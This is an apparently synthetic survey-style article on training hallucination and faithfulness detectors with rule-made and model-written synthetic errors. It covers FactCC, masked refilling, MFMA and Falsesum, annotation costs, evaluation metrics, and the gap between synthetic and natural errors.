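# Training hallucination and factuality detectors on synthetic errors, and the gap between synthetic and real errors

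## Detectors of unfaithful text and the shortage of labelled errors

Language models often write text based on a source, for example when they summarize an article, answer a question from retrieved documents, or describe a restaurant from a database record. Sometimes the text contains statements that the source does not support, which most of the literature calls hallucinations. A faithfulness detector is a separate model that takes the source and the generated text and judges whether the source supports the text.

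CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, illustrate the task with a line of science fiction. In the source, a man called Deckard has earned a commission and can now buy his wife, whose name is Iran, a Nubian goat from Animal Row in Los Angeles. Here are three sentences that a model might write as a summary:

| Claim | Relation to the source | Label |
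|---|---|---|
| "Deckard can now purchase an animal for his wife" | follows from it | faithful |
| "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" | contradicts it: Iran is the wife, and the goat is in Los Angeles | intrinsic error |
| "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" | the source neither states it nor rules it out | extrinsic error |

The last claim is true, but it still counts as an error because the source does not support it. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, while factuality is agreement with the world, and a statement can have one without the other. If a newspaper misprints a date and a summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but false. Fact checking compares a statement with all available knowledge, whereas a faithfulness detector compares it with one document, which may itself be wrong.

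Researchers usually treat the task as natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if it cannot be true when the premise is, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. With the source as premise, the goat sentences are labelled entailment, contradiction and neutral, in that order. A detector usually needs only a yes or a no, so neutral sentences count as errors along with contradictions. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* that a document should entail everything in its summary.

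The fit between the two tasks is loose, though. The NLI datasets of the time paired short single sentences, whereas a summary sentence may merge facts from several paragraphs or depend on a pronoun explained elsewhere. Falke and colleagues tried five ready-made NLI models on news summaries. They scored a summary of $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ against a document $D$ as

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j),$$

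where $N(d, s_j)$ is the model's probability that the source sentence $d$ entails $s_j$. They then used the score to pick the best of five candidate summaries. Without it, 42% of the top-ranked summaries in their validation sample were incorrect. With the best model the figure was 28%, although every document in the sample had at least one correct candidate. One article reported that a former prime minister's house had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% to the claim that the house had been built for inspection. Those models are long obsolete, but failures of this kind are why people began to train detectors on the task itself, and for that they needed labelled errors.

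### Verdicts and scores

A detector can give one verdict on a whole response, a verdict on each claim, or a mark on each span of words that lacks support. CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators for minimal spans, the smallest stretch of text one would have to change to make the response faithful. In the second goat sentence that is "in Iran", or perhaps just "Iran". Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, note that labels can mostly be converted only from smaller units to larger ones. Marked spans can be combined into a verdict on the response, but that verdict does not show where the error is. Under the usual rule for combining labels, one unsupported sentence makes the whole response unfaithful.

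The standard measures all come from a table of four counts. Suppose a detector checks 200 claims, 20 of which contain an error:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Supported claim | 18 | 162 | 180 |

Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, 14 of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 14 of 32, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 54%. Plain accuracy is 88%, which sounds good until one notices that a detector that passes everything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy removes that trick by averaging the accuracy on each class:

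$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{14}{20} + \frac{162}{180}\right) = 80\%.$$

The detector that passes everything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

Many detectors return an error score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as an error. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates these scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen supported one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every error ranks above every supported claim. A detector with a high AUROC can still work badly if its threshold is badly chosen.

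Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that contain an error. If the same detector checks 1,000 claims with the same 20 errors, it still catches 14 of them, but at the same false-alarm rate it now flags 98 good claims. Precision falls to 12.5% and F1 to 21%, while balanced accuracy stays at 80%. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "supported" is the positive class, F1 for the original 200 claims is 93% instead of 54%. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers in five languages, treats "supported" as positive, which is harmless there because it reports balanced accuracy.

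Recall alone is just as easy to misread. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to a question and treats inconsistency among them as a sign of error. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a dataset of human-labelled model outputs, one version had a recall of 94%, but its precision was 21% and its plain accuracy 36% because it flagged nearly everything.

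### Why people have labelled so few errors

Good models make few errors, so annotators spend most of their time reading correct text. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. Their dataset, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences, but at that rate annotators would have to check about 17,000 against their sources to collect 1,000 errors.

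Dataset builders make up for this shortage by arranging for more errors. CH-Wang and colleagues adjusted their prompts until an older model, Llama 2 13B, gave a usable mix of faithful and unfaithful responses. Chen and colleagues, building a question-answering benchmark called TRIVIA+, first put their questions to a large commercial model. They kept only the questions where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, then collected answers from two further models. In the resulting dataset, 35% of the responses contain an error. When the team split the data by wording overlap, the detectors' AUROC differed by 0.05 at most, which suggests that the filter didn't make the errors much easier to detect. However, the error rate no longer resembles what a user of those models would encounter.

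Long sources make every label more expensive. The extreme case is still *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which readers checked summaries of 26 recent novels averaging 121,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). To keep costs down, the researchers hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, but labelling one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200. The project produced 3,158 labelled claims for $5,200, and only 247 were labelled "unfaithful", or about $21 per error. For the best summarizer, Claude 3 Opus, annotators marked 2.1% of claims as unfaithful and another 6.7% as partly supported.

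Shorter texts take less time to annotate, but the work is still slow. The English part of MEMERAG took 5.5 minutes per question, even though annotators had at most five retrieved passages to read and software highlighted the relevant sentences. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence in the document was the slowest step, and they also built a highlighting tool. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries with sources of up to 100,000 tokens, still gives the cost of manual annotation as a main obstacle. Two annotators checked 204 summaries from its test set of 600, and automatic procedures labelled the training set.

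Then there is disagreement, which money only partly fixes. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the work that introduced the detector FactCC, tried to collect labels through crowdsourcing and gave up because agreement and quality were too low. They labelled 931 development examples and 503 test examples themselves. In support they cited Falke and colleagues, for whom agreement reached a kappa of 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.)

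Crowdworkers did somewhat better in the original experiment than the citation suggests. Falke and colleagues pooled the crowd's labels and compared the result with a gold standard that two people from their lab had made for 140 sentences. The figure therefore measures how well a pooled crowd matches experts, not how well crowdworkers match one another. Agreement was substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74. Paying nine workers to label every sentence would still be expensive for a training set of any size.

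Training annotators helps, but less than one might hope. Chen and colleagues gave 18 people two rounds of training, after which individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time. The team collected up to six labels per sample. CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot, rewrote their guidelines and had three people label everything. Their kappas were between 0.39 and 0.55.

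Annotators agree less on some types of error than on others. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (roughly the same scale as kappa), was 0.56 on whether a summary contained an extrinsic error and only 0.19 on whether it contained an intrinsic one. The goat example suggests one possible reason. A reader could argue that nothing in the source strictly rules out buying a goat in Iran, and so label the second claim extrinsic.

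In the first pilot for MEMERAG, three annotators labelled each sentence of ten English answers either as supported or with one of seven kinds of mistake, and agreement was very low. Cutting the list to three kinds of mistake raised agreement to 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, another measure corrected for chance. Agreement rose to 0.81 on a set of three coarse labels ("Supported", "Not supported" and "Challenging to determine"), after the finer categories were moved to a second level and annotators were given a flow chart to guide their decisions.

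Since several things changed at once, one cannot credit the coarser labels alone. But agreement in the finished dataset is also higher on the coarse labels, at 0.84 to 0.93 depending on the language, than on the fine ones, where it is 0.18 to 0.63 even after extensive work on the guidelines. These figures are rough because they rest on ten questions per language. A larger companion set with five annotators per question shows the same pattern.

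Even careful annotators can disagree about whether a document supports a sentence, because the answer can depend on outside knowledge. In one VeriGray document, the golfer Jack Nicklaus gets his first green jacket in 1963 and has six by 1986. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will call this supported, and others will not. Ding and colleagues created a separate category for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. About 9% of sentences fell into it, so for GPT-5 the doubtful cases may well outnumber the clear errors.

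Even a settled human label can be wrong by the strict rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with human verdicts on the whole summary. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average of the sentence judgments better than the minimum for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right. In three collections of human-labelled text, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A manual review confirmed 37 of 51 such sentences as real errors. The sample is small, but it means that a detector can score lower for being stricter than the annotators were.

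### Where the errors in a dataset come from

Kryściński and colleagues judged a large human-labelled training set "prohibitively expensive" and produced their training errors by rule. Most detectors since then have also learned from pseudo-data: examples whose errors, labels or both come from an automatic procedure. Belikova and Rykov sort datasets by how the errors got into them, and they distinguish three origins:

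- **Natural** errors are ones a model made while doing its ordinary task, and somebody found them afterwards. RAGTruth is an example.
- **Semi-natural** errors also come from the model, but under conditions chosen to provoke them. The builders of PsiloQA withheld the text that a model needed to answer the question. Those of HaluEval-Wild selected real user queries that were likely to trip a model up.
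- **Synthetic** errors are deliberate. The builders of HADES altered existing text, and those of HaluEval had a model write wrong answers on request.

The line between natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors is not sharp. Chen and colleagues call the errors in TRIVIA+ organic, their word for natural, and nobody edited the outputs. But they selected questions that were likely to cause failures, which is close to what Belikova and Rykov mean by semi-natural. *LongNovel* combines errors of different origins. Some come from ordinary summaries that other models then judged, and others from models instructed to rewrite human summaries. The origin of an error is also separate from the origin of its label. A natural error can have a label from a person or a pseudo-label from a model.

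All this bears on how to read a detector's score. Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B\left(\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}(d(x,y,E)),\,\ell\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the input to the generating model, $y$ its output, $E$ the evidence (for faithfulness, the source) and $\ell$ the label. $\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}$ converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark expects, for instance by applying a threshold or adding up spans. $\mu_B$ is the metric, and the expectation is an average over the benchmark's examples $D_B$. Only $d$ belongs to the detector alone, so the score depends on the dataset as well as the detector.

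A detector's score can also change greatly with the test examples, the source of the labels and the unit of annotation. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's synthetic errors but below 0.7 on natural ones. They also prompted a language model to act as a judge, with three examples in the prompt. Its F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.93 when the test labels came from the same judge without the examples, and 0.69 when they came from people. Belikova and Rykov scored one fixed prediction against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, each with its usual metric, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

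## Errors made by rule

FactCC set the pattern for training a detector on synthetic errors. Before writing any rules, Kryściński and colleagues studied the output of 2019 news summarizers. Those systems mostly reworded single sentences from the article, and their mistakes usually involved a wrong name, number or pronoun. Wrong negations and lapses of common sense were rarer. A program can imitate most of these errors by taking a sentence from the article, which the article therefore supports, and changing a word or two. The result can be labeled without anyone reading it.

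### Generating the examples

The procedure needs only a collection of unlabelled articles, preferably of the kind that the summarizer works on. For each article $d$, the program picks one sentence $s$ at random and builds two sets of examples:

$$D^+ = \{(d,s)\} \cup \{(d,t(s)) : t \in T^+\}, \qquad D^- = \{(d,u(c)) : (d,c) \in D^+,\ u \in T^-\}.$$

Pairs in $D^+$ get the label "consistent" and pairs in $D^-$ the label "inconsistent". The transformations in $T^+$ are meant to preserve the meaning. They are all back-translations: Google's translation service turns the sentence into French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Russian and then back into English, which usually changes the wording a little. The transformations in $T^-$ are meant to change the meaning:

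- **Entity swap.** A tagging program finds the people, places and institutions in the sentence and in the article. The rule replaces one in the sentence with a different one from the article, chosen at random. A person can turn into a place this way, and in one of the paper's examples the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- **Number swap.** The rule does the same with dates and other numbers.
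- **Pronoun swap.** A gendered pronoun gives way to another of the same grammatical kind, so "his" can become "your" but not "him".
- **Negation.** The rule adds "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb such as "was" or "would", or removes it if it is already there.

The program also adds noise by randomly duplicating or deleting words in each claim, with a preset probability for each word. The noise doesn't change the claim's label, because summarizers sometimes produced such glitches and the detector was supposed to tolerate them.

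Suppose an article reads: "Fairview began building a tram line in 2024. Mayor Anna Keller said she would open the line in 2027. Keller's chief engineer, Tom Reyes, had asked for more time." If the program picks the second sentence, it might produce these examples:

| Step | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled sentence | Mayor Anna Keller said she would open the line in 2027. | consistent |
| Back-translation | Mayor Anna Keller said she would inaugurate the line in 2027. | consistent |
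| Entity swap | Mayor Tom Reyes said she would open the line in 2027. | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Mayor Anna Keller said she would open the line in 2024. | inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Mayor Anna Keller said he would open the line in 2027. | inconsistent |
| Negation | Mayor Anna Keller said she wouldn't open the line in 2027. | inconsistent |
| Noise, on the sampled sentence | Mayor Anna Keller said she she would open the line in 2027. | consistent |

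The four meaning-changing rules apply to the paraphrase too, so the sentence and one paraphrase can yield eight negatives. A sentence without a pronoun or a number yields fewer. Kryściński and colleagues generated 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent, from the CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles.

### The detector and its test

FactCC is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. BERT reads the article and the claim as one sequence, with a special marker at the start, and computes a vector for each token that depends on all the other tokens. A single added layer uses the marker's vector to classify the claim as consistent or inconsistent with the article. Training took an average of 23 hours on eight graphics processors.

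The program can record which sentence it copied and which words it changed, so the same data can also train a model to locate errors. A variant called FactCCX has extra outputs that predict the start and end of two spans: the article passage that should support the claim and the part of the claim that is wrong. One article quoted the publicist Angela Moore as saying that the musician B.B. King was back home resting. A summarizer wrote that Moore was back home resting, and FactCCX flagged the claim. When crowdworkers saw the model's highlights, their average time per claim fell from 225 to 178 seconds and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

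The main test used 503 human-labelled sentences from summarizers described in ten papers, so its errors were natural. For comparison, the team trained the same BERT model on two datasets of human-written claims: MNLI, which covers general inference, and FEVER, which covers fact-checking and is based on Wikipedia.

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | F1 on errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.51% | 0.09 |
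| FEVER | 52.07% | 0.09 |
| Rule-made errors (FactCC) | 74.15% | 0.51 |
| Rule-made errors with spans (FactCCX) | 72.88% | 0.50 |

*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that the test set has 62 inconsistent sentences and 441 consistent ones. Given these scores, FactCC must have caught about 36 of the 62 errors and wrongly flagged about 43 consistent sentences. The two comparison models caught about three errors each.

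FactCC counted as a success for synthetic data because BERT found more than half of summarizers' errors after training on a million mechanical edits, but missed nearly all of them after training on claims written by people. Kryściński and colleagues attribute the difference to the domain, since the other datasets don't look like news summaries and may not contain the errors that summarizers make. Anyone with a collection of articles could repeat the procedure at little cost.

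The method still relied on some human labels, because the team used its 931 labelled development sentences to decide which saved version of the model to keep. FactCC's lead was also much smaller on Falke and colleagues' ranking test, in which a model sees a correct and an incorrect claim about the same article sentence and should prefer the correct one. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs wrongly, against 32.1% for BERT trained on MNLI.

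The MNLI model outperformed FactCC on more heavily reworded summaries, reversing the order on the original test. The 2020 version of the paper by Kryściński and colleagues adds a test on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries whose wording differs greatly from the article's. FactCC's balanced accuracy on XSum was 54.11%, below the MNLI model's 59.92%. Its score on the original test was now 72.65%. The paper's explanation is that people wrote the MNLI claims in their own words, whereas the rules never produce a paraphrase that draws on several sentences.

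The F1 scores in the published version are not comparable with the earlier 0.51. FactCC now gets 0.86 on the original test, but so does the MNLI model, and the FEVER model gets 0.88. These figures match plain accuracy.

### What rules provide and what they miss

Rules can produce labels cheaply and in any quantity. They also give the exact position of each error, because a program can record its own edit, whereas a human annotator has to decide where an error begins and ends. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), by Goyal and Durrett, uses these recorded edits to turn FactCC's sentence labels into span labels, and compares rule-made errors with the types that summarizers make.

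The weakness is that every FactCC example stays close to one sentence of the article. Natural errors need not. Here are three claims about the tram line that none of the rules could make from that article:

- "Residents protested against the tram line." This is an invented event, and the article has no sentence about a protest for a rule to edit.
- "Keller had asked for more time to open the line in 2027." This wrongly fuses the second and third sentences.
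- "The mayor admitted that the tram project was in trouble." The distortion runs through the whole sentence, and no single word is the wrong one.

In one of the natural errors that Kryściński and colleagues give as examples, a summarizer merged two people into one. The article reported that police could not yet extradite the mother of a quadriplegic man, and the summary described a quadriplegic man awaiting extradition. Another summary dated the video game Space Invaders to 1970, where the article had "late 1970's". A number swap would make that mistake only if 1970 appeared elsewhere in the article.

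The team found that most of the sentences FactCC misjudged contained common-sense mistakes, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write as rules. The published version of the paper also mentions claims whose support is scattered across the article, and both versions mention errors of time and of reference, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

*InFi-Check* (2026) uses more elaborate rules. It constructs errors by merging two related claims under one subject, adding unsupported details, and compressing phrases, for instance shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Because a program cannot determine whether a shorter phrase distorts the meaning, a language model checks the compressions in two stages.

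Covering the right type of error may not be enough either. Lee and colleagues trained models to correct summaries, using reference summaries in which they had swapped one entity for another of the same type. Their models gave the right result in about 91% of synthetic test cases. Since half of those cases contained no error, the models must have restored at least four in five of the swapped entities. But the best model fixed only nine of the 62 inconsistent sentences from FactCC's test set. Some of those errors presumably didn't involve entities, so the comparison is a little unfair, though failing on other types of error is also the problem with training on a single type. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) reports a similar gap within synthetic data. A model trained on swapped words did well on held-out swaps but poorly on test data made in other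 ways.

A more recent study compared synthetic and real errors of roughly the same form. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. They classed 30 as phrase-level errors, which replacing a word cannot reproduce. They wrote replacement rules for the common word and number errors and applied the rules to other Nikkei articles. GPT-5.4, with six examples in its prompt and no source to consult, reached a word-level F1 of 52.0% on the rule-made errors and 16.9% on 147 of the real ones, all of which a word replacement could fix.

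These were journalists' mistakes about the world, so the figures don't apply directly to faithfulness. Still, the real errors were much harder to find than artificial ones of a similar form. The team suggests that the real errors depend more on background knowledge.

### Wrong labels

A rule assigns its label without checking whether the edit changed the meaning. In the tram article, the entity swap could replace "Anna Keller" with "Keller", since the two strings differ and both appear in the text. The resulting sentence, "Mayor Keller said she would open the line in 2027", is still faithful but would be labeled "inconsistent". Noise can also make a label wrong if it deletes the "n't" that the negation rule has just added, which restores the original sentence but leaves the "inconsistent" label in place.

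Mistakes also occur in the other direction, when a paraphrase changes the meaning. In the paper's example of back-translation, "bribery charges" against three city officials become "bribery allegations", and "the picture" becomes "photos". The label remains "consistent", although an allegation is weaker than a charge and "photos" means more than one picture. A detector trained on many such pairs would learn to accept small distortions.

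Kryściński and colleagues don't estimate how many of their million labels are wrong, but Iwamoto and colleagues give some idea of the error rate for their own rules. Some of their replacements were synonyms, such as two Japanese words for Europe, so they used a language model to look for these among the entity and antonym swaps. In all, they filtered out about 20% of the generated data. A manual check of the test set still found 30 cases with no factual error, and another 75 in which the replacement was easy to spot or made the sentence ungrammatical. They had already dropped a rule for confusions between near-synonyms because it so often failed to produce an error. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of corrupted scientific answers, uses an NLI model to screen out synonym swaps, and human annotators then check what remains.

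Rules can also mislabel individual words. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, trained a detector to find errors in translations from Sinhala to English. They corrupted correct English translations with four rules (entity swaps, number changes, antonyms, and exchanges of subject and object) and sampled loose rewordings from a translation model. To label the rewordings, a program compared them with the correct translation and marked new words as errors unless their spelling was at least 80% similar to that of a nearby original word. This method accepts "color" for "colour" but marks "stated" as an error where the original had "said". It also accepts some real changes. In a sample of 20 words with 80% to 90% similarity, only 11 were harmless variants. The detector seems to have learned from the wrong labels, since the team found false alarms on synonyms when they inspected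 its output on real translations.

### Rule-made errors in 2025 and 2026

FactCC is outdated, but its rules are still used, often in fields or languages where labelled errors are especially scarce. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) check whether the conclusion of a cancer scan report agrees with the findings above it. Their rules swap left and right, exchange body sites such as lung and liver, and change the severity of disease. Two further rules replace the whole conclusion with one from another report. They trained a BERT-style model with 15 million parameters on these errors. It reached a balanced accuracy of 94.4% on synthetic errors, compared with 84.0% for the best of three much larger models that they only prompted.

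The same team found seven real errors that clinicians had later documented. The best small model caught four, all confusions of left and right, a type of error that the rules had produced in its training data. It missed two typos and an omitted negation, which no rule imitated directly. Seven cases are too few to measure performance reliably, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model detects only the types of error it was trained on.

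Rules also determine the mix of errors, because each rule applies only to text that contains something it can change. Warr and colleagues' three keyword rules each applied to between 48% and 56% of the conclusions, so the team sampled those errors more often in training. In Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's data, 12,718 of the 32,577 corrupted sentences started from an antonym swap and only 937 from a changed number. Nothing suggests that translation systems make errors in those proportions. Their detector's AUROC on synthetic test data was 0.970. On 1,485 real inputs, it flagged between 51 and 433 translations, depending on the translation system, but there were no human labels to show how many of those flags were correct.

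*In RAG We Trust* (2026) applies entity, number and negation edits to the source instead of the claim, to test how systems that answer from retrieved passages handle false ones. Many passages contain nothing the rules can edit, so the test software counts the edits that took effect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) includes a detector that is trained on similar edits but takes a language model's internal activations as input. Its AUROC on RAGTruth's natural errors was at most 0.57. None of the other 21 methods tested did better, so the rules are not necessarily the cause.

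Some builders now use rules only to insert errors, not to choose them. In *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a language model proposes a small replacement for a piece of text that must occur exactly once in the answer. An ordinary program then makes the change and records which characters it affected. The recorded positions are as reliable as FactCC's, and the choice of error no longer depends on a list of swaps.

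## Errors written by language models

A language model can write kinds of errors that rules don't produce, such as invented events and wrongly fused sentences, and the result usually reads like something a summarizer might produce. The labels are less certain, however, because a model that fills a gap in a text may fill it correctly. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related trade-off in which a negative example has to be truly inconsistent with the source but also stay close to it, and a method that achieves one tends to fail at the other.

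### Low-ranked candidates

A text generator can return a ranked list of outputs instead of just one. In beam search, it extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The top candidate is usually faithful to the input, while lower-ranked candidates are more likely to depart from it.

Goyal and Durrett used this drift in their 2020 work on dependency-level entailment. They took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase of a sentence and labelled every new grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object, as unsupported. If "open the line" becomes "close the line", the link between "close" and "line" is new and is labelled unsupported. The link between "inaugurate" and "line" gets the same label, even though "inaugurate the line" is a good paraphrase.

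*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) tested how often a language model's lower-ranked candidates are wrong. The researchers hid one phrase of a reference summary, gave a model the article, and filled the gap with candidates the model ranked between fifth and fifteenth. In a manual check of 500 examples, more than 90% of the replacements were incorrect.

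The model trained on this data corrects summaries instead of detecting errors, and it was evaluated with automatic detectors rather than human labels. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, it left the FactCC score almost unchanged (75.8 before correction, 75.5 after), while a corrector trained on rule-generated errors lowered the score to 50.0.

### Masking and refilling

In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) start from a correct text, such as a human translation or a reference summary. They hide a random share of the words, up to 60% for translations and 40% for summaries, and replace some others with random words. BART, a language model pretrained to restore damaged text, then rebuilds the sentence. It does not receive the source, so it fills the gaps with words that fit the remaining text.

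The labels come from edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. The program finds the edits that turn the rebuilt text back into the original, and marks every word those edits delete or replace.

The tram article from the previous section can serve as an example again. Suppose the reference summary repeats its second sentence, "Mayor Anna Keller said she would open the line in 2027." The procedure might then run like this:

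- **Damaged text:** "Mayor Anna Keller said she would [gap] the line [gap]."
- **Rebuilt text:** "Mayor Anna Keller said she would extend the line to the airport."
- **Labels:** "extend" and the three words of "to the airport" are unsupported, and the other eight words are supported.

The article doesn't mention an airport, and no entity swap could have introduced one. The labels can still be wrong. If BART had written "the tram line", the program would have marked "tram" as an error, although the article supports it. If BART drops a "not" and makes a sentence false, the program marks no error, because the missing word has no position in the new text to label.

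The detector can also learn a shortcut. During training, it receives the source, the original text and the rebuilt text. Since the labels record the differences between the two versions, the detector could predict them by comparing those versions and ignoring the source. In use, it has no correct version to compare with. Zhou and colleagues' summary detector performed poorly without the original, so they kept it and looked for ways to make the comparison less useful.

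One remedy is dropout, which here means deleting a random share of the original's words from the input (30% for translations, 50% for summaries). The other is to paraphrase the original, damage and rebuild the paraphrase, and label the result against the paraphrase, while still giving the detector the original. Suppose the paraphrase has "inaugurate" where the original has "open". If "inaugurate" is still there after the rebuilding, it is labeled "supported" even though the original doesn't contain it, so a detector that only compares texts will mislabel it.

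Paraphrasing raised F1 on one system's translations from 63.7 to 65.8, but on summaries it cut F1 from 61.7 to 38.2 when the paraphrases came from a summarization model. Zhou and colleagues point out that such models add unsupported content, which the procedure then labels as supported. Precision hardly changed but recall fell from 67% to 29%, as one would expect of a detector that has learned to label real errors as supported.

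On human-labelled Chinese-to-English translations from two systems, the detector had F1 scores of 65.8 and 41.9. The best simple baseline, which flagged words that an alignment program could not match to the source, scored 29.5 and 9.9. On XSum summaries from four systems, the detector's F1 ranged from 55 to 66, two to four points above a program that looked for synonyms in the article.

The XSum F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Annotators had marked between 38% and 53% of the words as unsupported, so a detector that flagged every word would have scored between 55 and 69. The detector did learn something, since its precision was well above the base rate, but F1 barely reflects this. In the translations, only 11% to 18% of words were unsupported, so flagging every word would score at most 31, and the detector's scores are a real improvement over that baseline.

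### Summaries with parts hidden

BART's guesses can be far off topic when it has no access to the source. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a summary describes the football manager Guus Hiddink as coach of Russia. A model that filled gaps in the summary without the article called him President of Russia, an error few summarizers would make.

Their method, MFMA, gives the model part of the article. A program hides a share $\gamma_A$ of the names and noun phrases in the article and a share $\gamma_S$ of those in the reference summary. BART learns to restore the full summary $S$ from the masked article $\bar{A}$ and the masked summary $\bar{S}$ by minimizing

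$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(S_t \mid S_{<t}, \bar{S}_{\gamma_S}, \bar{A}_{\gamma_A}),$$

where $S_t$ is the summary's $t$-th token and $S_{<t}$ is everything before it. The team trained BART on half of the CNN/DailyMail training set and had it fill in masked summaries from the other half. Every restored summary got the label "inconsistent" and every untouched reference summary the label "consistent".

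The amount of masking determines how many of those labels are right. When 40% of the names and noun phrases in an article about a tropical storm were hidden, the model reproduced the reference summary almost word for word, but the method would still have labelled the output inconsistent. With 80% hidden, the model gave the storm's speed as 12 mph instead of 6 and replaced "little change in strength" with "a significant increase". Hiding everything leads to irrelevant guesses again. The best setting hid 60% of these phrases in the article and 80% in the summary.

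The detector itself was ELECTRA, a model about the size of BERT. The team trained the same model on FactCC's data for comparison. These are the balanced accuracies on human-labelled summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles:

| Test set | Trained on FactCC data | Trained on MFMA data |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's test set | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| SummEval | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| QAGS | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| FRANK | 63.9% | 69.2% |
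| Average | 68.2% | 73.9% |

Most of MFMA's average gain comes from FactCC's own test set, and the team had also used that test's human-labelled development examples to choose the masking ratios. On the other three test sets, MFMA leads by about three points on average. On three test sets of XSum summaries, it trails slightly, with 60.9% against 61.2%.

*Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) controls more closely what goes into the gaps. A parser extracts the predicates (what happened) and arguments (who, to whom, where) from the article and its reference summary. Falsesum then shuffles them into two lists and blanks out some phrases in the summary. T5, a small language model, learns to restore the summary using the lists. To produce errors, Falsesum removes the correct phrases from the lists, so the model has to fill the gaps with something else.

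A code word in the input sets the type of error. T5 learns to fill gaps from the lists when training examples are marked "intrinsic", because the lists contain the correct phrases. Examples marked "extrinsic" have lists without the correct phrases, so T5 learns to supply its own. In one reference summary, two Pennsylvania judges pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. With the intrinsic code, T5 wrote that many of the children faced the charges, using a mention of children from elsewhere in the article. In another summary, an alliance was pressing for action at a climate conference. With the extrinsic code, T5 wrote that the alliance was planning to limit emissions.

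Utama and colleagues trained one detector on the MNLI inference dataset plus 100,000 Falsesum examples, and another on MNLI plus 100,000 FactCC examples. Averaged over four human-labelled tests, the Falsesum detector scored 74.2, the FactCC detector 69.0, and a detector trained on MNLI alone 51.4. The Falsesum detector outscored the FactCC detector on all four: FactCC's test and development sets combined (83.5 to 73.9), Falke and colleagues' ranking test (72.9 to 67.3), QAGS (75.1 to 73.5) and SummEval (65.2 to 60.0). Leaving the intrinsic errors out of Falsesum lowered the score by 5.0 points, and leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.2.

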